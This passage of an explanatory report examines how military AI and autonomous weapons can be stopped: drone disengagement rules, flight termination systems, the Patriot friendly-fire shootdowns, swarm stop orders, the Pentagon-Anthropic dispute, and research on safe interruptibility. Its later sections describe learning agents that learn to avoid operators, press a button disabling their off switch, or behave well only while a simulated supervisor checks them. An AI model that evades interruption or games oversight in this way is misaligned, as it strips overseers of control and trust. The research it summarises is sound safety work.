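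The current directive relies more on its rule that a weapon must end an engagement, or get more input from its operator, if it cannot finish within the intended time and area. If the link to the operator has failed, the weapon cannot get that input and must end the engagement. Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the 2012 text limited only time, and concludes that the Department cannot field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography".

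These limits work without a link because the weapon can carry its own clock and map. If a commander allows a drone 12 minutes inside a box of 2 by 3 kilometers, false satellite signals might lead it out of the box, but they would not stop a separate onboard clock. At 30 meters per second, the drone could fly at most 21.6 kilometers before time ran out. However, the directive sets no maximum time or area, so a commander who wanted a month-long search of an entire sea could presumably write limits that allow one.

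Another change in 2023 made some operators more dependent on the link. Supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against sudden or massed attacks can skip senior review. Under the 2012 text, as Scharre explains, this exemption applied only if people were in the same place as the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 text removed that condition. It still defines a supervised weapon as one designed to let operators intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but a distant operator cannot intervene through a jammed link.

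### Drones that finish an attack alone

Both sides in Ukraine have used drones that can attack after their links fail. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, according to Just Security. Each quadcopter could then adjust its path without a radio signal, identify and prioritize targets by computer vision, and detonate on impact. Russia's V2U, deployed in February 2025, can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. Just Security also reported in July 2026 that earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 drone could pursue a selected target after losing contact, though operators mostly flew them until the final dive.

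The American principle doesn't bind Ukraine or Russia, but their drones show what "able to be disengaged" can mean in practice. An operator can cancel the attack until the link fails. After that, only the drone's own checks can stop it, for example by steering the drone into open ground if its time runs out or its camera loses the target. The 2020 wording allows a drone to rely on its own checks in this way, but the Coons-Reed bill would not, unless one of its exceptions applied.

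American policy already accepts some weapons that operators can't recall after launch. The directive classes a weapon that homes in on a target chosen by an operator as semi-autonomous, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) includes certain "fire and forget" missiles in that category. Supporters of drones that can complete an attack without contact with an operator can fairly compare them to these missiles, or to artillery shells. They can also argue that a drone that aborts its attack whenever it is jammed is of little use in a war where jamming is common, and may still hurt someone where it falls.

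The comparison is persuasive for the last few seconds of a flight but much weaker for a long search. A drone that locks onto a truck from 800 meters away and flies at 40 meters per second arrives in 20 seconds, during which a pedestrian might walk 30 meters. In half an hour, a truck traveling at 15 meters per second could drive 27 kilometers, and civilians could have taken the place of the soldiers the operator saw. If the V2U works as reported, the comparison is weaker still, because the drone can attack a target that no operator has approved. Under the directive, such a drone would count as autonomous even if its orders limited it to one model of tank, because a type of target is not a "specific target group".

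### Flight termination

The most mature technology for stopping a machine by command comes from missile and rocket testing. A flight termination system lets a safety officer end a flight that is leaving its permitted area, for example by shutting off the engine or setting off a charge that breaks up the vehicle. It normally has its own receiver and batteries, so it can still work if the guidance computer fails.

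American test ranges, including Patuxent River, share a standard for flight termination systems called RCC 319. Its June edition, the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), covers components from radio receivers to explosive charges, as well as parachutes and fuel shutdown valves. Its analyses include battery capacity, the radio link and bent connector pins. It also covers fail-safe designs, which can end a flight automatically when they lose the command signal. Each performance requirement comes with a recommended solution, which becomes an enforceable contract term once the parties adapt it to a particular vehicle. A program office could use the same format for the governable principle.

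The best-known reliability figure in this field is 0.999 at 95% confidence. This means engineers have enough evidence to be 95% confident that the system will work at least 999 times in 1,000. NASA set this as the minimum goal for the system that could destroy the space shuttle's boosters, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required it for commercial rocket launches. Showing this level of reliability by testing alone would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, so engineers predicted reliability from component data. The regulations required a statistically valid model that accounted for storage, transport, maintenance and operating conditions.

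Redundancy makes 0.999 reliability attainable. If two receivers fail independently, each 3% of the time, both fail together only 0.09% of the time. The ground equipment and the equipment on the rocket each had to meet the 0.999 requirement. If each only just met it and they failed independently, the two together would work about 99.8% of the time. The regulations also required that no single fault in the ground equipment could block a termination command or send one by mistake.

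A combat drone could use the same engineering but could not count on the same reliability. Range staff control the radio frequencies, clear the area below and know the planned flight path, and nobody is trying to jam their signals. Their decision to end a flight is also simpler, because it depends largely on the vehicle's position. The 0.999 figure covers only the equipment, not the safety officer's judgment.

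### The off switch as a hazard

A termination system that works correctly can still destroy an aircraft by mistake. On 29 March 1999, a Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone that the Air Force was still testing, was flying over the China Lake range in California. Testers at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, who did not know it was in the air, transmitted a termination signal while checking their equipment. The Global Hawk received the signal, terminated its flight and crashed. The Air Force traced the accident to poor coordination of radio frequencies between the ranges.

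According to news reports relayed by the blog Christian Fighter Pilot, a Pentagon testing office found that an operator's headset wire had pressed the spacebar and started a Fire Scout helicopter's self-destruct mechanism. The account is secondhand, but it illustrates why designers usually require separate commands to arm and to fire.

Accidental stops can easily outnumber necessary ones. Suppose a fleet needs one emergency stop in 100,000 flight hours but has an accidental stop every 10,000 hours. It will then have ten accidental stops for each necessary one. Those ten stops will interrupt ten patrols if the command makes a drone hover, or destroy ten drones if it sets off a charge.

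An enemy might also try to send the deactivation command. If every drone in a fleet shared one secret key for authenticating commands, an enemy who extracted it from a wreck could deactivate them all. Digital signatures reduce this risk because the key that creates signatures stays at the ground station, and each drone carries only a key that can check signatures but not create them. An enemy who broke into the ground station could still send validly signed commands.

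The supplier may also be able to deactivate a system, for instance through its control of software updates. According to Small Wars Journal, the June 2026 presidential memorandum uses contracts to bar vendors from disabling a system without federal approval. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that the restriction also covers materially modifying an AI system.

### Stopping every member of a swarm

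The more drones in a swarm, the more likely it is that at least one will not obey a stop order. If each of N drones obeys with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that they all stop is pᴺ.

| Chance that one drone stops | All of 10 stop | All of 100 stop | All of 1,000 stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

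Even if every drone matched the 0.999 reliability of a flight termination system, a swarm of 1,000 would probably have at least one drone that failed to stop. Failures also cluster in practice, since a hill or a jammer may cut off a whole group at once and a software fault may affect every drone. The drones can relay the order to one another, which helps those behind the hill, but a relay would spread a mistaken stop order too. The operator also needs a count of the drones that have stopped, because a silent drone may have crashed, or it may have missed the order and still be attacking.

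A swarm's ability to absorb losses can interfere with a stop order. If an enemy shoots down ten drones, a well-designed swarm reassigns their targets to the others. If ten drones instead receive a stop order that the others miss, the same software may treat the ten as lost and send replacements to finish the attack. Designers can avoid this by having the order cancel the task for the whole swarm, so that any drone that receives the cancellation will not take over the task.

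A more dependable method is to make permission expire. Each drone might have permission to attack for only 60 seconds after the latest authenticated signal, and the ground station would renew it every ten seconds. To stop the swarm, the operator stops renewing permission, and every drone with a working clock holds fire within a minute, including those that no message can reach. However, an enemy could also disarm the swarm by jamming it for a minute. A commander might accept that risk for an attack near a town but refuse it for a swarm defending a base.

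## Whether people can intervene in time, and who may

Every stop by command begins with a person's decision. The time budget for the depot's patrol drone allowed the operator three seconds to decide, assuming that the operator was watching, recognized the problem and felt free to act. In 2003, US Army crews shot down two friendly aircraft even though they had the power to veto their own missiles.

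### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) draws on more than 35 years of his work with the system as an Army engineering psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorizes the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

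The logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, far above any friendly aircraft. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to handle each step. Afterward, according to Hawley, the Army relied on the automatic mode while cutting its crews' training and experience.

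Patriot did its main job well in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, with eight successes and one probable success, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With about 60 Patriot units in the field, the Board estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to occur at least once.

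The first aircraft shot down was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait in March. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the crew fired in what it believed was self-defense, killing both airmen. A Patriot crew sees the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, as MIT Technology Review explains, and the system sends a coded query that friendly aircraft should answer. US Central Command attributed the incident to a faulty transponder on the Tornado and found that the crew had followed its rules, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. The Board faulted the whole identification system because it had also performed poorly in training exercises.

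The crew would have had very little time to doubt the icon. An anti-radiation missile flying at 700 meters per second, for example, would cover 30 kilometers in 43 seconds. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, later described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any shot, so they had units put their launchers on standby. Patriot stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". In April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the order caused them to fire. An interceptor launched at the false track hit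 a Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director, who could have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley disagreed because he doubted that the crew knew it had engaged an aircraft. The crew's screen showed a ballistic missile, so aborting would have seemed to mean letting it through.

### Why the veto went unused

Both crews had a veto but no good reason to use it. The Defense Science Board found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", because it had no links for comparing its tracks with those of radar planes and Navy ships. Even its connection to battalion headquarters was sometimes weak. The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*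 (2003), controllers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles, and some of their skills in tracking aircraft had weakened.

Policy at the time required "positive human control", which Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined. In his experience, developers and users thought that little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" satisfied the requirement. He concludes that a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in effect, fully automated.

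Hawley warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he has some stake in having been right. But the Board, working separately, also blamed the automatic procedure and the crews' trust in it, and recommended more operator control.

The Air Force's response shows the danger of too strong a veto. After the second shootdown, it barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

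### Experiments on trusting a machine

Automation bias is psychologists' term for excessive reliance on an automated system. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn that it can erode a user's ability to control an AI system even when a human is nominally in charge.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023, journal version 2024) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, randomly right or wrong, and could switch answers.

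People switched in 23% of these rounds. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. People with a little familiarity with AI seem to defer to it more because of that familiarity than they would with none.

However, these figures include switches to the right answer. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in the untimed practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so taking advice was often sensible.

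Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer for themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), and the civilians 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%). The cadets also switched answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, while the matched civilians switched about as often for tested and untested advisers.

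This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military education made the difference. The cadets were volunteers, took the test three years later, and were better at the task to begin with, scoring 77% in practice against 52%. A gap remained after adjusting for practice scores.

They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would be serious undertrust. That figure is probably inflated, because the trial count seems to include rounds in which people already agreed with the AI and had no reason to switch. If 702 civilians each did five easy rounds and received AI advice in four-ninths of them, there would be about 1,560 trials, close to the 1,592 in the analysis.

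Neither experiment closely resembles the task of stopping a weapon. Participants made their own decision first and then received advice, whereas the operator of a Patriot in automatic mode must interrupt a machine that is already acting. The errors that matter most for an off switch are errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure them.

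### What makes a human stop usable

The more machines one person supervises, the less time that person has to intervene in each. Suppose an operator watches 20 armed drones by viewing each camera for five seconds in turn, returning to each drone every 100 seconds. If a drone's mistake is visible only in the last three seconds before impact, the operator has an 8% chance of seeing any of it, and even then may not have time to react.

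What the drones do by default matters as much as how quickly an operator can intervene. A distracted operator will miss targets if the drones need approval for each shot, but will let every mistake through if they fire until someone objects. Firing by default may still be necessary against a mass missile attack, which would overwhelm people who insisted on approving each shot. Hawley himself supports a high level of automation in that case.

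Operators also need information from outside the system they are judging. The Tornado's crew might have survived if the battery had received another radar's track of the aircraft. For the truck-finding drone, a second source could be a radio call to nearby troops. Operators must also know what their own commands will do. The F/A-18 was lost because the tactical director did not know, or forgot in the moment, that "ready" meant "fire".

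Training has to include cases where the machine is wrong. Hawley criticizes the Army's earlier courses for rote drills that taught crews to complete procedures rather than question what the screen showed. After 2003, the Army began teaching crews to query Patriot's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that the courses were not much longer and that similar incidents still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

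Intervening in time becomes harder as systems become more reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose a system errs once in 100 decisions and its supervisor catches 80% of the errors, so that 20 in 10,000 decisions go wrong. If engineers cut the error rate tenfold but the supervisor becomes less vigilant and catches only 20%, 8 in 10,000 go wrong. The tenfold improvement in the system then reduces uncaught errors only by a factor of 2.5.

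Finally, operators need the freedom to use the control. Patriot's crews worked in a command climate that reinforced trust in the system. An operator who wrongly stops a weapon may let a real missile through, while one who lets it fire can usually say they followed procedure. A commander who wants operators to use a veto has to accept some unnecessary stops and avoid punishing operators for making them in good faith.

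### Who should hold the off switch

Since the 2020 principle leaves open who must be able to stop a system, there are four plausible holders of the off switch.

| Holder | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Sees the system's current behavior | May lack time, or trust the display too much |
| Commander | Knows the purpose and the wider situation | Is further from events, and subordinates may misread an order |
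| Vendor | Knows the model and its faults | Usually cannot see the mission and is outside the chain of command |
| Machine | Reacts fastest and needs no link | Can apply only the limits and judgments its developers built in |

These holders can share control. For example, an onboard monitor might enforce a drone's boundary, while its operator can cancel an attack and the commander can ground the fleet. DoDD 3000.09 focuses on commanders and operators and requires human judgment over the use of force. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the requirement does not mean manual control. A commander can satisfy it by assessing the situation and deciding to launch a weapon that then operates alone. In that case, the last human decision comes before the weapon has found a target.

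The White House memorandum of June 2026 largely excludes the vendor from intervening. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company has the capability, without federal approval, to disable, degrade or materially modify a system that troops depend on. Agencies must also terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, as far as the law permits, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

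The word "capability" makes this a technical demand as well as a legal one. A company that promises never to switch off a model on its own servers still has the capability to do so. An agency could remove that capability by running the model on government computers and installing only updates that its own staff had tested and signed. But a vendor that discovered a dangerous fault would then be unable to stop the system itself and would have to persuade the government to do so.

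### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The memorandum followed a dispute between the Department and Anthropic over this kind of control. In July 2025 the Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four AI companies, including Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The dispute over weapons concerned a possible use of Claude; the Congressional Research Service reported in April 2026 that no public evidence showed the Department using Claude, or any other leading model, inside an autonomous weapon.

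The conflict grew after the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in which Claude reportedly played a part. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation, and that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding.

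On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" within three days. The company refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. On 6 March the Department ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

The courts have split over the two designations. On 27 August a federal judge in California set one aside. The judge called the government's record of its reasons "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026) and found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation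 by two votes to one, under a broader law, so the Department can keep Claude out of its systems. Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

### Availability against reliability

The government's best argument is that soldiers must know their tools will work. A commander who plans an operation around a model cannot risk a company withdrawing it halfway through, particularly a company that does not know what the operation is for. Elected leaders and the officers under them are accountable for the use of force, whereas a vendor is accountable to its owners. If every supplier added its own forbidden uses, a commander would also have to check every contract before combining their products. A vendor's good motives don't remove these problems.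 The appeals court accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but held that the legal test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Anthropic's best argument is that the technology is not ready. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons might be critical to national defense, but said today's leading models "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". A developer has seen its model fail in ways that a customer has not. Anthropic also stated its limits openly in a contract, which matters because a commander can plan around a known restriction, or buy another model, but cannot plan around a secret one. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had aimed the law at subversion and not at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

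Both arguments are incomplete. Amodei's judgment concerned the models of early 2026, and Judge Gregory Katsas said at the May hearing that "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today", as quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A limit based on reliability therefore requires retesting the models regularly. On the other side, the chain of command determines who may decide to field a weapon but does not make the weapon reliable. Katsas and another judge also raised the Pentagon's concern that Claude is opaque. If the Department cannot tell whether a vendor has altered a model's behavior, it will also struggle to show that the model is safe to put in a weapon.

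The government's own action also interrupted the supply. Anthropic noted that the Department had required the company to keep providing Claude for up to six months while banning other contractors from using it. Preventing vendors from shutting off a model protects troops from a vendor's decision to withdraw it, but not from the same decision by their own government.

### Governable by the state but not by its maker

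*No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the appeals court it has no "kill switch" for Claude and no access to it once the Department deploys it. Anthropic added that the Department can test models before deploying them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). If Anthropic's account is right, the Department can shut Claude down but Anthropic cannot.

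Suppose guards at an Army depot use a language-model agent to sort a patrol drone's alerts, and the agent runs on an Army server. The guard commander can shut it off at any time, while its developer cannot see that it is running. This arrangement satisfies the governable principle. If the agent ran on the developer's servers instead, either the commander or the developer could stop it, unless the contract gave the Army no means of doing so. In that case, only the developer could govern the system, not the state.

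The appeals court was more concerned with the slower control Anthropic has through training, which shapes the behavior of each new version of Claude. The court observed that the Department cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". Suppose the developer trains the next version of the depot's agent to refuse to track people. The developer intended the refusal but the guard commander did not, and an off switch would not help because the agent already does too little.

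The Army could keep the old version, but it would then miss any improvements and security fixes in the new one. It could also retrain the model if it had the weights (the numbers adjusted during training) and engineers who understood them. A contract can forbid a vendor from changing a model without approval, but the Army still needs people who can recognize what has changed.

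## Interruptibility: whether a learning system adapts to being stopped

Stopping a system that is still learning can change what it learns. When an operator interrupts a drone during training, the drone earns less reward, so it may learn to avoid places where people stop it. A learning system is interruptible if it learns neither to avoid interruption nor to seek it. The governable principle does not mention interruptibility, but the ability to disengage a drone is less useful if the drone has learned to avoid places where operators can do so.

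### The warehouse robot

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside. Sorting earns a reward of 0.6, and carrying earns 1 because it matters more. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so the robot earns nothing. If each job counts as one step, going outside earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, although nobody meant to change its job.

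The depot's patrol drone could develop the same bias if it learned while on duty and guards often stopped it near the gate to let a helicopter land.

Orseau and Armstrong define an interruption scheme with three parts, written ⟨I, θ, π^INT⟩. The function I(h) is 1 if the history h of actions and observations calls for an interruption, for example because an operator has sent a stop signal, and 0 if it does not. (Values in between are also possible.) The interruption policy π^INT is the behavior that the scheme imposes, such as hovering. The number θ_t is the probability that the system obeys an interruption at step t. If π is the system's own policy, the policy it actually follows is

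INT^θ(π)(a|h) = θ_t I(h) π^INT(a|h) + (1 − θ_t I(h)) π(a|h)

where π(a|h) is the probability of choosing action a after history h. If an operator sends a stop signal and θ_t is 0.9, the drone hovers with a probability of 90% and otherwise follows its own policy.

A safely interruptible system eventually acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Let V^π(h) be the total discounted reward that a policy π can expect after history h without further interruptions, and let π* be the best such policy. If h_t is the history that the interrupted learner has produced by step t, then π is safely interruptible if, for every I and π^INT, there is some sequence θ_t rising to 1 for which

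V^π*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) → 0

with probability 1. A weaker version requires only the average gap to shrink to zero. For the warehouse robot, this means learning to carry boxes as if it never rained. The definition concerns only what the system learns, so it does not show that a stop button works.

### Why Q-learning has the property and Sarsa does not

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. Both keep a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move one entry part of the way toward a target based on the reward r and the new state s′:

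Q-learning: r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a_next)

Q-learning uses the best action available in the new state, while Sarsa uses a_next, the action that the system actually takes there.

In an example adapted from one of Orseau and Armstrong's proofs, a drone earns 0.9 points per step for watching a quiet stretch of fence. It earns 1 point for flying to the gate and 1 more for every step it stays there. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, flying to the gate and staying there is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2 points, and watching the quiet stretch is worth 1.8.

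Now suppose a guard nearly always sends the drone back from the gate, for no points. Q-learning still values the flight to the gate at 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, because the best action there is to stay. Sarsa uses the value of going back, which is 0 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9, so it values the flight at 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45. Because that is less than 1.8, a drone trained with Sarsa learns to avoid the gate.

Orseau and Armstrong's Safe Sarsa algorithm replaces a_next in the update target with an action drawn from the drone's own policy, regardless of what the guard made the drone do. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposed instead giving an interrupted system false signals that it is still working and earning reward.

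### What the theorems assume

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa require a finite number of states and actions, and the system must be able to reach every state from every other. A real drone that can crash does not meet the reachability condition. The system must also try every action in every state infinitely often. In the example, Q-learning can learn that staying at the gate is worth 2 points only if the drone sometimes stays there.

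For this reason θ_t has to start below 1, so the system ignores some stop signals while it learns. The theorem allows the schedule θ = 1 − c′/√n, where n is the number of visits to a state and c′ is a constant between 0 and 1. With c′ = 1, the drone obeys 90% of stops after 100 visits, 99% after 10,000 and 99.9% after a million. The theorem also allows 1 − c′/log t, but that schedule would take about 10⁴³ steps to reach 99%. A smaller c′ makes the drone obey sooner but explore more slowly.

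The patrol drone's contract requires it to obey at least 99 stop commands in 100, so this kind of learning should be done in a simulator, where ignoring a stop harms nobody. The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa also assume a table with an entry for every state and action, but the patrol drone's controller is a neural network. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether algorithms that adjust a policy directly, which engineers often use to train robots, are easy to make safely interruptible.

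### Several learners

One system can also learn from another's interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes control and brakes, which costs both cars reward. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, and when snow falls, Adam is afraid to slow down.

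Their alternative definition, dynamic safe interruptibility, requires the systems to keep exploring every combination of states and actions. It also requires that

P(Q_{t+1} | Q_t, s, a, θ) = P(Q_{t+1} | Q_t, s, a)

Once the current estimates, state and action are known, the probability of obeying interruptions must not affect the next update. Q-learners that observe everyone's actions can meet this requirement, but those that observe only their own cannot. Suppose two robots earn a point whenever they both choose A or both choose B. If people often force one robot to choose B, the other learns that A earns few points, but it can't tell that the interruptions are the cause.

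El Mhamdi and colleagues solve this by telling every learner when any of them has been interrupted, and by deleting those steps from the training data. A drone swarm that learned in the field would need a communication link to carry that signal, and an enemy could jam the link.

### The off-switch test

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple test in which a simulated robot crosses a grid. The robot loses one point per step and gains 50 at the goal. The short route passes through a tile where, half the time, an interruption freezes the robot until the 100-step episode ends. On a longer route, the robot can press a button that disables the interruption.

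*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses the test and gives scores of 42 for an uninterrupted trip by the short route and 38 for the detour. A frozen robot scores about −100, so the short route averages about −29. A system that simply maximizes its reward will therefore press the button.

Leike and colleagues tested two neural-network algorithms. A2C, which like Sarsa learns the value of the policy it is following, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not. Rainbow's result depended on how it was programmed. When an interruption replaced the action it had proposed, Rainbow had to learn from the action the robot executed instead.

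In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) ran the same test with four algorithms. Agents trained with Q-learning or a Sarsa variant that works like Safe Sarsa did not press the button. Agents trained with ordinary Sarsa or an evolutionary algorithm that searches directly for the policy with the highest reward pressed it.

Ignoring interruptions has a drawback. In another test, the robot could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves then became random. The algorithms that had left the off switch alone drank the whisky, while those that had pressed the button avoided it. A drone trained to ignore interruptions might similarly fail to allow for a damaged motor, unless its engineers modeled the damage as part of the environment.

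Langlois and Everitt's most worrying result for testers came from a supervisor that first ran each policy in a simulation, then blocked it in reality if it had exploited a flaw in the reward. In all 100 training runs, the evolutionary algorithm produced a policy that behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw in both, so the supervisor blocked it. Langlois and Everitt considered this preferable because it exposed the flaw.

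The off-switch test is still used, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes it in a suite for language-model agents. But the term "interruptibility" has broadened. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it means that operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and that the agent cannot tamper with the controls. *Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) treats the narrower learning problem as part of corrigibility, which also covers systems that reason about shutdown in advance.

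### Controllers that no longer learn

A controller cannot learn from being stopped in service if its weights are frozen. Orseau and Armstrong note that engineers can train a system first and add the interruption scheme afterward. If the depot's contractor does this, the warehouse robot's problem cannot arise on patrol.

A stop can still disturb a frozen controller if it has a memory, a set of numbers that summarizes recent observations and changes at every step. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) simulated a drone with such a controller flying through traffic while a supervisor sometimes took over the steering. The memory kept updating while the drone flew a path the controller had not chosen. Afterward, the memory held less usable information about the task, and the drone was more likely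 to collide.

The best redesign in the study, which gives the controller information about the interruption, cut these later collisions by 74% without making uninterrupted flights worse. The simulation covered one drone flying at constant speed in a horizontal plane, so the figure may not hold for a real aircraft. Still, testers who check a stop command should keep watching the drone after it resumes its patrol.

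### Training with safety overrides

A controller that trains with a safety filter in a simulator may come to depend on it. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) reports that a standard algorithm trained this way collided in 98% of episodes after the filter was removed. During training, the filter had turned many unsafe proposals into the same safe action, so the algorithm credited the unsafe proposals with safe outcomes. The filter also kept near-collisions out of the training data.

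As with Rainbow, part of the remedy was to learn from the executed actions. Gadipudi and colleagues also trained their controllers to imitate the filter's corrections in artificial near-collisions. These controllers completed 1,800 simulated episodes without a collision, using only local observations and no filter.

Another option is to use the same filter in training and in service, as *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) does, so that the controller learns to avoid needless overrides. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training under a filter does not have to limit a controller's eventual performance.

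Avoiding overrides is desirable when they mark real hazards, as when a drone brakes near a boundary before its monitor intervenes. It isn't desirable when the drone skips the gate just to avoid the guards. Engineers therefore have to decide which kinds of interruption contain information about the task, instead of making the controller ignore them all.

### Retraining on stops from the field

A contractor faces the same decision when retraining a controller on records from service. A stop shows that an operator wanted the drone to break off, but not what it should have done instead. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, simulated a lunar lander with a supervisor that stopped it when it descended too fast near the ground. When trained only to minimize stops, the lander learned to avoid the ground altogether.

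Their alternative also penalizes departures from the earlier policy, π₀. It maximizes the expected value of

Σ_t γᵗ (−φ(s_t, a_t) − ωD(π‖π₀))

where φ is the probability of a stop, D measures how much the new policy's choices differ from the old one's, and ω sets how much that difference counts. With this method, the lander learned to land. The method depends on an earlier policy that contains useful information about the task. When they built that policy from stop signals alone, it succeeded nearly half the time, and retraining barely changed its performance. The supervisors in these experiments were also programs, not people.

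Suppose guards stop the patrol drone 40 times in a month, including 30 times near the gate to let helicopters land. Retraining that penalized every stop would teach the drone to avoid the gate. Deleting the records of stops could cause a different bias. El Mhamdi and colleagues' deletion method works because, in their model, interruptions do not depend on what happens next. If guards stopped the drone whenever a gust blew it off course, deleting those records would remove many of the gusts, and the new controller would train on unrealistically calm weather. Having guards record why they stopped the drone would be safer, because engineers could then treat helicopter landings and flying errors differently.

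### A check that a buyer could request

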